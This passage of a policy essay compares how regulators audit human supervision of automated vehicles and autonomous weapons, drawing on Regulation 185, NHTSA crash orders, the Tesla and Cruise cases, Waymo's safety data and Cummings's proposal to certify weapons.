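Regulation 185 requires a data storage system for automated driving. TRL, a British transport research company, compares this to an aircraft's "black box". According to a summary of draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the system must record two kinds of data:

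- time-stamped events, such as when someone switches a feature on or off, when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain, and when it starts a fallback;
- continuous data around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors.

An April 2026 correction listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. That is long enough to show many collisions but may be too short to show how supervision failed. Under Regulation 157, a driver has at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop, so the images could start after the request. In one US collision described in a British paper of May 2026, the first two alerts to the driver lasted a combined 13 seconds. The auditor would have to rely on the time-stamped events to reconstruct the start of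 the sequence.

Outsiders must also be able to read the data. Otherwise, investigators might need the manufacturer to explain the evidence against it. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, the draft Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to make the data retrievable through an electronic interface, in standard formats and with information on how to interpret them.

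The rules still have gaps. In October 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that the regulation does not require a record when someone remotely disables an automated feature. Without that record, an auditor could see that a vehicle stopped but not that a person had stopped it. The group responsible for the recorder has also discussed near misses, but it must first agree on what counts as one.

### Reporting and safety management audits

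The draft Global Technical Regulation has three layers of reporting after a vehicle goes on sale. Manufacturers notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and report periodically on broader trends, as Consumer Reports (2026) explained in comments to the US regulator. The European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also combine a safety management system with reporting on vehicles in use.

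The definition of a critical occurrence is unsettled. The United Kingdom called it logically inconsistent, and the European Commission wants objective, measurable criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission has also proposed "leading" indicators, such as near misses and risky behaviour, alongside "lagging" ones such as crashes. Leading indicators are essential for auditing supervision because drivers can ignore the road thousands of times before one of them crashes.

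Manufacturers must also have internal and external audits of their safety management systems. An audit that checks only whether documents exist can be of little use. Two July 2026 proposals would move the regulation's guidance toward such audits, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One would delete an expectation that manufacturers actively develop and maintain competence, and focus instead on whether training plans exist and someone maintains them. The other would refer to the existence of communication channels instead of "effective communication channels". Both changes would make an auditor's work more predictable, but a company could have a training plan and a reporting hotline that nobody uses. The auditor should pick a real warning from a driver or remote operator and trace who read it, what they decided and whether anything changed.

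The Commission's October proposals would require that trail, with explicit links from findings to corrective action and to a review of the approval. They would also divide duties between the manufacturer and the company that operates the vehicles. For Britain, TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework* suggests that the manufacturer write an operating manual with monitoring requirements for the vehicle, which the operator would use to set out its own duties in a safety case for the deployment. An auditor of remote supervision needs records from both, since the manufacturer may hold the vehicle's data while the operator holds the staff rosters.

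Consumer Reports warns that, without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough. Periodic reports could have the same problem if the manufacturer chooses what to count and nobody checks the underlying logs.

### The US crash reporting order

NHTSA's order on reporting crashes of Level 2 and automated driving systems dates from 2021. The third version, in force since June 2025, requires a report within five days if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash:

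- killed someone or sent someone to hospital;
- set off an airbag;
- involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- for automated driving systems only, led to a vehicle being towed away.

Companies report other crashes of automated driving systems monthly, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The 30-second window is useful because a company can't avoid reporting a crash by pointing out that the system switched itself off just before impact.

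The current version also no longer requires companies to update a report at fixed intervals when they have nothing new to add, or to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, as a 2026 notice from NHTSA explains. This saves paperwork, but companies no longer have to state that they had nothing to report for a given month. An auditor who finds no reports has to check insurance claims, police records or repair data to see whether there were any crashes.

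The order alone is a poor basis for measuring supervision. It does not collect the distance driven with each system on, so nobody can turn its crash counts into rates. It also leaves out trips on which the driver was inattentive but nothing happened.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. It expanded the investigation in June 2022 to examine whether the system encouraged drivers to supervise it badly.

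The agency's closing report, of April 2024, covered 956 crashes up to August 2023. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
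| The car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the steering assistance | 111 |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. Investigators reconstructed what drivers could have seen and found that in 59 crashes the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. In the crashes they analysed, most drivers braked or steered very late or not at all.

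NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use it, and that drivers expected more of it than it could do. Foreseeable misuse appeared to have contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed in December 2023 to recall about two million cars, nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States with its steering feature, Autosteer.

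The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a new one, RQ24-009, into whether the remedy worked. Tesla had reported 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. In a May 2024 letter to Tesla, the agency said its researchers had found no difference between the attention warnings before and after the update. It also planned to examine what happened when a driver covered the cabin camera.

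The inquiry was still open in late 2025, and NHTSA had not yet published a finding on the remedy. Anyone citing the case can check the agency's public database for a later outcome under that number.

The 20 crashes do not show that the update failed, because two million cars could have had fewer crashes per mile than before and still produced 20. To judge whether the update worked, NHTSA needs a reliable count of crashes and the miles driven with Autosteer on, both before and after the update. NHTSA could not get that count from Tesla's data, because Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes that the police record.

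The research finding on warnings is stronger evidence because the update was supposed to change how the car kept drivers engaged. Tesla and the regulator could have agreed on a measure beforehand, such as a 50% fall in long looks away from the road. They could also have sent the update to a random half of the cars a few weeks early and compared the two halves to see whether drivers behaved differently. A regulator might hesitate to delay a safety fix for the other half, but large software updates often go out in stages anyway.

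### The Cruise crash

In San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road, knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, but it hit her and ran over her before it stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

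Cruise, which General Motors controlled, met officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the employees in those meetings knew or should have known about the dragging. The employees intended to play the full video and let officials see the dragging for themselves. In some meetings a bad internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging.

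California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. The department received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video at the first meeting. But a bad connection cannot explain why Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

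The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to collisions. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find proof that employees had intended to mislead them about the crash.

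The regulators needed the complete file before the company chose how to present it. Better sensors or a bigger memory would not have helped, because the car had already recorded what happened. A crash report should also require a written timeline from the first detection of danger until the vehicle finally stops. Regulation 185's mandatory images might not cover that whole period, because a car could pause and then move again more than seven seconds after the trigger, when the images have ended.

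No person approved the car's second movement in this case. After any collision with a person, the audit should establish whether the car was supposed to wait for someone to check the scene, and whether remote staff could see the area around and under it.

### Military records and who can see them

After an exercise or a fight, US units hold an after-action review, in which the people involved discuss what they meant to do, what happened and why. This is a good way to learn quickly, but people under stress misremember. The auditor should compare each account with the system's log, as the Navy's investigators did after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. The auditor should keep both records, because a mistaken memory can be evidence of a confusing display.

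Serious accidents get formal investigations. US forces keep safety investigations, in which investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, separate from legal ones, which can lead to punishment. Operators are more likely to admit that they approved a target without looking if the admission can't end their careers. But confidentiality also means that outsiders may never see the most useful testimony.

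Inspectors general can audit a programme without waiting for an accident, and they do not answer to the office that bought the weapon. But the Secretary of Defense can legally stop the department's inspector general from examining matters such as sensitive operational plans and intelligence. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. For a weapon in combat, those matters may include the engagement criteria and recordings that auditors most need to assess supervision.

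The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, and a monitoring regime before fielding that can identify changes in the environment, data inputs and use. It does not specify which fields the logs must contain. The department's test director decides what data programmes collect after initial operational testing, and that office has lost most of its civilian posts.

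Some proposals focus on the machine. *Autonomous Systems*, a volume for NATO policymakers edited by Williams and Scharre, includes a chapter by Tom Keeley, a maker of decision software, on auditing and tracing a system's internal algorithms. Such an audit could explain why a weapon chose a target, but it would not show what the operator saw.

The Arms Control Association describes an incident repository in the Senate committee's draft defence bill that could reveal when several units had narrowly avoided the same mistake. But its categories of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses might not cover a case like the Vincennes, in which the crew made a mistake although the machine was right. The repository should also include wrong vetoes, approvals given too quickly to involve a real decision, and occasions when an operator prevented an error.

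Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, is a model with more power. It accepts reports of safety occurrences by any means, including phone and email, and can order corrective action. Under DASA's *Occurrence reporting*, organisations should correct a potentially unsafe condition without waiting for the regulator's response. The scheme covers aviation safety, not judgement about the use of force, but it shows that a military can have a safety regulator with authority over its own units.

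Supervision can be audited independently even when details of the weapon are secret. Auditors with security clearances could examine the full logs and publish yearly totals of engagements, vetoes and misidentifications, leaving out the weapon's settings. Even totals might help an enemy during a war, so it would be reasonable to delay publication by a year or two. If the totals were never published, the public would have to trust the organisation being audited.

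### When a change calls for new tests

An approval covers a particular combination of machine, people and conditions. The table shows how the main rules treat a change in each and suggests which tests of the human role to repeat.

| Change | US weapons rules | Vehicle rules | Human test to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | Tests after any change; new senior review if the algorithms differ substantially | Manufacturer assesses the effect on the approval and notifies the authority of relevant changes | Planted errors, timed overrides |
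| New mission or targets | New senior review if the difference is substantial | New use must fit the approved safety case | Full trial with the new targets or tasks |
| New operating area | New senior review if the environment differs substantially | New area must fall within the operational design domain | Local scenes, weather and communication links |
| Fewer supervisors, or a new display | No automatic senior review, but monitoring must detect relevant changes in use | Depends on what the approval and safety case assumed | Workload and long-shift trials |

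Directive 3000.09 does not define "substantially", so a programme could split a large change into many small ones and argue that none is substantial. An auditor should compare the current weapon with the version officials last approved, not only with last month's version.

The directive also requires that weapons using AI can be reprogrammed quickly, so that their makers can correct unintended behaviour. It sets no deadline for crews to train and take tests on the new version. A unit could receive a fix overnight and spend weeks supervising software whose behaviour it no longer knows.

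Vehicle rules on updates are still developing. Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, has sections on software identification and on modifying an approved vehicle type (UNECE, 2024). For automated driving, the drafters have listed system updates and their thresholds as work for the next phase of Regulation 185. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" for manufacturers, under which authorities would audit how a company develops and changes its models and would not have to reapprove each update. This is sensible for an update that improves lane-keeping without changing the user's task, but it would be risky for one that changes when the system requests help, because auditing the development process does not show how users will respond.

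An update that reduces software errors can still make supervision worse. Suppose software makes an error in 1% of cases and its supervisors miss 20% of those errors, so 0.2% of cases end in an uncaught error. An update then halves the software's error rate to 0.5%. Because the supervisors now see fewer errors, they trust the system more and miss 60% of the errors it makes, which raises the rate of uncaught errors to 0.3%. Testing the new software alone would show an improvement, so the manufacturer or programme office has to test the supervisors again as well, after they have had several weeks to get used to the update.

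## Deciding what can be carried over between vehicles and weapons

Testers can usually borrow a method from the other domain, but rarely its pass mark. They can plant errors and time the response with both drivers and air defence crews. But "if in doubt, stop", a sensible rule for a robotaxi, could get an air defence crew killed during a missile attack.

### Comparing the domains

For each difference between vehicles and weapons, the table lists a vehicle test or rule that carries over to weapons, one that would need changes, and one that does not carry over.

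| Difference | Transfers | Needs changing | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences: a weapon destroys on purpose, and one mistake can kill hundreds | Setting the permitted failure rate by the expected harm | Severity scales, which must include retaliation and missiles that get through | "Safer than the average person" as a sufficient standard |
| Time to decide: a weapon's time budget depends on the enemy | Calculating the time budget | Takeover trials, which need several targets at once | A fixed wait, such as the ten seconds in Regulation 157 |
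| Cost of each error: a needless stop is usually cheap on a road and can be deadly in air defence | Measuring hit and false-alarm rates | The pass mark for each rate | "If in doubt, stop" |
| Safe fallback: most cars can stop, but a battery under attack has no safe state | Cutting the link and leaving requests unanswered | The definition of a safe state, mission by mission | Stopping as the answer to every failure |
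| Opponents: few people try to make a car fail | Test cases chosen at random and kept secret | Approvals, which need expiry dates and a team playing the enemy | Predicting failures from past frequencies |
| Operating data: cars drive constantly, while weapons seldom fire | Time-stamped logs | Public crash reports, which become secret records for cleared auditors | Proof by distance driven |
| Right answer: nobody may learn who or what a target was | Planted errors, because the tester knows the truth | Incident reviews, which need evidence from outside the unit | Scoring supervisors on outcomes alone |

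Whether a machine has a safe way to stop is a better guide to which tests to borrow than whether it is a weapon. A drone searching for a target can often climb away or disarm itself over empty ground, so its testers can copy much of what robotaxi testers do when they cut the radio link. An air-defense battery facing an incoming missile has no comparable safe option.

Service records are much less useful when nobody knows what the right decision was. After a road crash, investigators can measure where both cars were, but when an operator vetoes an engagement and the aircraft turns away, nobody may ever learn whether it was hostile. Armed forces therefore need more trials in which the tester decides beforehand which targets are hostile.

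Some weapons rules could also improve vehicle rules. If vehicle regulators counted human error as a failure of the system, as Directive 3000.09 does, a carmaker could no longer dismiss a late takeover as the user's fault.

The directive's duty to design systems that allow for human judgement carries over less well to vehicles. Firlej and Taeihagh found no such duty in US vehicle rules, under which the safety driver was a temporary backup until the cars were safe enough. Leaving it out is reasonable for a driverless car, since an untrained passenger's judgement adds little, but not for driver assistance, which relies on the driver's judgement throughout. This difference between the vehicle rules and the directive also explains much of the dispute over weapons. Supporters of human control want a person involved for legal and moral reasons as well as for safety, so a good safety record alone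 would not satisfy them.

### When a supervisor should intervene

A supervisor can intervene when the machine is right, or do nothing when it is wrong. Let p be the probability that the machine is wrong, Cu the cost of a needless intervention and Cm the cost of a missed one. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cu, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × Cm. Intervening is therefore better when:

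p > Cu / (Cu + Cm)

The costs in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | Cu | Cm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi can pull over at a quiet roadside, or may hit someone | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A car can brake hard in fast traffic, or may hit someone | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| A veto may let a missile through that would do as much harm as a wrong shot | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The missile would kill 10 people, but the track may be a friendly jet with a crew of two | 10 | 2 | 83% |
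| The missile would kill 10 people, but the track may be an airliner carrying 290 | 10 | 290 | 3.3% |

At the quiet roadside, a supervisor should stop the robotaxi even if its software is 99.8% likely to be right. In air defence, the threshold for a veto depends heavily on what the track would be if the software were wrong. For the same missile threat, a crew should veto if there is a 4% chance that the track is an airliner, but would be indifferent between vetoing and firing if there were an 83% chance that it is a friendly jet. A test that reports a single rate for all wrong engagements would not show whether crews make this distinction.

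A supervisor with a low threshold may still need strong evidence before acting, because errors may be rarer still. Suppose a car is wrong in one moment in 100,000. To raise p to a threshold of 0.1%, its supervisor needs a clue that is about 100 times more likely when the car is wrong than when it is right. If a weapon is wrong in one proposal in 100, a clue of almost the same strength raises p to a threshold of 50%. The two supervisors need about equally strong evidence, although their thresholds differ 500-fold.

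Whether a supervisor is worth having also depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless veto. If they are equally harmful, an operator who stops 8 wrong engagements and about 50 right ones does more harm than good. The operator becomes worthwhile only when a missed error is more than about six times as harmful as a needless veto. A robotaxi supervisor with the same record would be very useful if a missed error were 1,000 times as harmful.

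The formula leaves out the option of waiting for more information, which is often the best choice until the time budget runs out. It also oversimplifies stopping, which can do much more harm than the formula's value of 1 suggests. For example, the robotaxis that stalled during San Francisco's power cut delayed an ambulance.

Some people hold that wrongful killing cannot be weighed against other errors at all. If both kinds of error were weighted equally, the formula would let a crew fire at an aircraft it thought 40% likely to be friendly. Additional Protocol I requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, rather than applying such a ratio. Testers can partly respect the objection by first setting a limit on wrongful engagements, then using the formula only for choices within that limit.

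Someone still has to choose the limit on failures, and only a weapon that never fires could guarantee zero. Under Directive 3000.09, minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging may be right for a weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control.

### Waymo's safety record

The evidence on vehicles is much better than the evidence on weapons. Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over 271.3 million miles to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

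The method has four steps:

1. Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to NHTSA in which its car made contact, whoever was at fault.
2. It calculates a human crash rate from police reports and state mileage data for the same areas, leaving out freeways.
3. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them never reach the police.
4. It weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

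The adjustment in the third step makes Waymo look better, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for those crashes.

An outside study also supports the result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate for all crashes was 68% lower overall, but 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

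Critics object that the human benchmark covers everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. Vehicle age seems to explain little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Drunk driving is harder to remove from the comparison because nobody records how many miles sober people drive. Waymo's figures therefore show that its cars do better than current traffic, which is an easier standard than the UN's "competent and careful" driver.

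Professional drivers might also be a harder standard. A report by the group Impact NYC found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire drivers but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls the claim wrong. The finding is doubtful because none of Waymo's 271.3 million miles were in New York, and crash rates vary a lot between cities. A fair test would compare both groups on the same streets.

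The record has other gaps:

- **Deaths:** Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three in that distance.
- **Updates:** The figures combine every software version, so older miles could hide a recent update that made the cars worse.
- **Harm without a crash:** A stalled car that delays an ambulance does not appear in the figures.

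Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, says we don't know. That is fair for deaths, but too sceptical for injury crashes now that IIHS and Waymo have reached similar figures.

Other companies are harder to judge. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for judging safety claims because the data are inconsistent, and that IIHS considers current data collection too poor for continuous monitoring. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that account for distance driven above raw incident counts, but warns that these studies depend on matching the roads, places and operating conditions.

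Good statistics also do not show that other road users agreed to the trial. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier sees merit in a comparison with drug companies, which cannot skip trial rules on the grounds that patients would die of cancer anyway. People near a target have even less say in a weapons trial conducted in combat.

### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, but its cars soon had trouble with roadworks. The company paused the rides in May 2026 and told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen cases in which its cars had entered closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Freeway service resumed later in the year. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were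 slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on city streets.

The 82% figure covers only surface streets, so it is consistent with the ban. The company's cars had an excellent record on those streets but a recurring fault on freeways that earlier fixes had failed to correct. An argument from robotaxis to weapons has to account for much larger differences than those between streets and freeways.

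*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must now prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Waymo is still testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and these tests could supply the evidence. If the cars drove through 300 work zones without an incursion or a rescue by the specialist, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 1%.

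### Why weapons have no comparable record

Armed forces seldom publish their weapons' failures, and weapons fire too rarely to give precise failure rates. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties in 2003, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700, a thirtyfold range. Waymo's vehicles have had roughly 180 injury crashes, enough to estimate their rate to within about 15%.

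A ship's defences may run for years without firing. This is evidence that they do not fire at random, but not that they can distinguish an airliner from an attacker during a battle.

### The case for certification

Missy Cummings argues that the world should demand "meaningful human certification" of weapons instead of "meaningful human control". *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), her essay in Technology and Society, begins with two disasters that happened under human control. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. In 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because faulty maps and a poor review had produced the wrong coordinates.

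The F-15 pilots had little time to identify a moving target, and Cummings argues that people in that position often judge badly. Computer vision was even worse at this, so she would leave such targets to people for now. In Belgrade, the mistake came long before the aircraft took off. Cummings argues that for fixed, well-mapped targets, human control matters most in deciding what to attack and under what conditions. A Tomahawk cruise missile can already hit such targets more accurately than a pilot.

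Cummings proposes certification at two levels. A senior decision-maker would certify that the target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Industry and the military would then certify that the weapon can identify and engage that kind of target better than people in similar circumstances, with safeguards against hacking. She would also end the indemnity that protects American manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. She argues that if a weapon could do better than people against moving targets, there would be an obligation to use it.

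This standard is easier to test than "appropriate levels of human judgment". If people misidentify 2% of tracks in a trial, a weapon that completes 150 independent trials without a misidentification probably does no worse. But the testers have to put people and weapons through the same cases, because nobody knows how often people err in combat. They also have to choose which people to test, because a rested crew with a full radar picture is much harder to beat than a tired crew with a voice radio.

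Certifying the weapon does nothing about a bad choice of target. A more accurate bomb would still have hit the Chinese embassy.

### The Geneva Centre paper

In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, a February 2026 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Cummings uses failure data from self-driving cars because militaries don't share their own. She sorts California crashes from 2023 into four kinds.

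| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes for something that is not there, and the car behind hits it |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | Another car knocks a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car sees a cyclist but chooses a bad path |

Designers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, which caused 17% of the crashes. A simulator built from their list of hazards would have left out most of what went wrong. Cummings concludes that countries should build physical test ranges for weapons and agree on specific test protocols rather than rely on simulation. She also argues that weapons move too fast for meaningful oversight during an attack, which makes certification beforehand more important.

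The lesson about simulation is convincing, but a test range is a weaker remedy than it sounds, because it contains only what its staff think to put there. On public roads, vehicles met situations that nobody had planned. Logging the shots that software would have fired in real operations, as Porter and colleagues suggest, would help cover the situations that a range misses.

The figure for false detections is weaker evidence of danger. Cummings reports that another vehicle hits the car from behind in 50% of robotaxi crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers. These are shares of all crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a type of crash shrinks as a share when its rate falls faster than the total, so it follows that a type whose rate falls more slowly grows as a share. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a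 sixth in the human benchmark, yet Waymo had 48% fewer of them than the benchmark over the same distance.

Cummings also rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, because every company uses remote operators and "all self-driving is human-assisted driving". Waymo's figures cover its software and remote staff together, and that combined crash rate is the relevant measure for other road users. But the objection matters for weapons, because a military that removed its operators could not rely on the record of a fleet that used them.

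The paper is more critical of generative AI, which it calls highly unsuitable for weapons. Much of its evidence on spatial reasoning and mathematics is out of date because it comes from 2023 and 2024 models such as GPT-4. Its objection to unpredictability is less dated, since testers have to repeat each case many times if a weapon can respond differently to the same input.

Cummings nonetheless considers a ban on AI in weapons impractical, partly because the same technology runs household devices and aircraft. This is a poor argument because a treaty can ban a use without banning the technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans chlorine as a weapon but allows waterworks to use it. Cummings's own 2025 conference paper is titled *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control*.

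### Replies from law, dignity and responsibility

The legal reply, made by Human Rights Watch, is that human judgement is essential for complying with the laws of war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), concludes that well-designed and tested weapons can comply if a human commander or operator authorises their use. It adds that better target recognition could reduce misidentification, and therefore civilian deaths.

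Testers can examine part of this dispute by measuring how well a weapon distinguishes a tank from a bus, because they know which is which. They can't score proportionality this way, because it requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, and there is no set of correct answers to compare with. Cummings leaves that decision to the person who approves the target. The remaining disagreement is about how long the approval remains valid. A commander may approve an attack on an empty bridge at noon, but a convoy of refugees may have reached it by one o'clock. Approval should therefore expire sooner when the scene can change more.

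The dignity objection is that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it never makes a mistake, so certifying a low error rate cannot answer it. Ramos writes that targeting software strips people of their distinguishing features and compares patterns of pixels. António Guterres, as UN Secretary-General, called weapons that could target people by themselves "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable".

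Defenders of certification can reply that an artillery shell does not consider its victims either, and that an officer who approves a target in twenty seconds hardly does. This is a better argument against token human approval than for using a machine. The dignity objection is strongest against weapons that target people and weak against those that intercept missiles. Human Rights Watch partly follows this distinction in proposing to ban autonomous weapons that target people and require meaningful human control over all others.

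Assigning responsibility is a more practical problem. When Ramos's platoon fired on its own side, he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. If a certified weapon made a mistake, the official who approved the target, the test office and the manufacturer could each blame the others. Cummings's proposal to end manufacturers' indemnity would help, and so might a version of Britain's rule that a named company is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. But that rule would need a body to hear claims from the families of people killed in foreign wars, who usually cannot go to court at home as most crash victims can.

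### When the enemy adapts

A certificate is evidence about the cases tested. Next month's traffic will mostly resemble this month's, but an enemy will look for the cases in which a weapon fails and repeat them.

Suppose a weapon passes 3,000 trials without a misidentification, which puts its failure rate below about 0.1%. Its true rate is 0.02%, because it fails only when an object has one unusual radar signature. The enemy discovers this and builds decoys with that signature. If the decoys appear in three encounters out of ten, the same weapon fails 30% of the time, 1,500 times as often as before.

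Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that targeting software can give confident but wrong answers in a new environment, and that neither operators nor current systems can reliably notice these errors as they happen. Enemies can also corrupt the data the software learns from. These are reasons not to rely on certification alone, but a hurried operator may do no better.

Directive 3000.09 addresses the problem by requiring a new senior review when the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the reviewers considered. The review helps only if the military learns of a new countermeasure and acts before the countermeasure does much damage. There is little public evidence of how fast the process works. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through the process.

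Ramos suggests that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace. Those are sensible places to begin certifying, but a certificate should also depend on how much friendly and civilian traffic is nearby, because the Patriot system and the USS Vincennes both shot down the wrong aircraft.

California's freeway ban is a useful model for withdrawing a certificate. The regulator acted after repeated incidents, without waiting for an injury, and let the rest of the service continue. A weapon's certificate could list the countermeasures used in its tests and expire after a set period. It could also lapse for one kind of target after two unexplained misidentifications, and the crew would then have to approve each engagement with that kind of target or stop using the weapon against it. Approving engagements would require crews to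 have kept practising the judgement that the certificate had allowed them to stop using.
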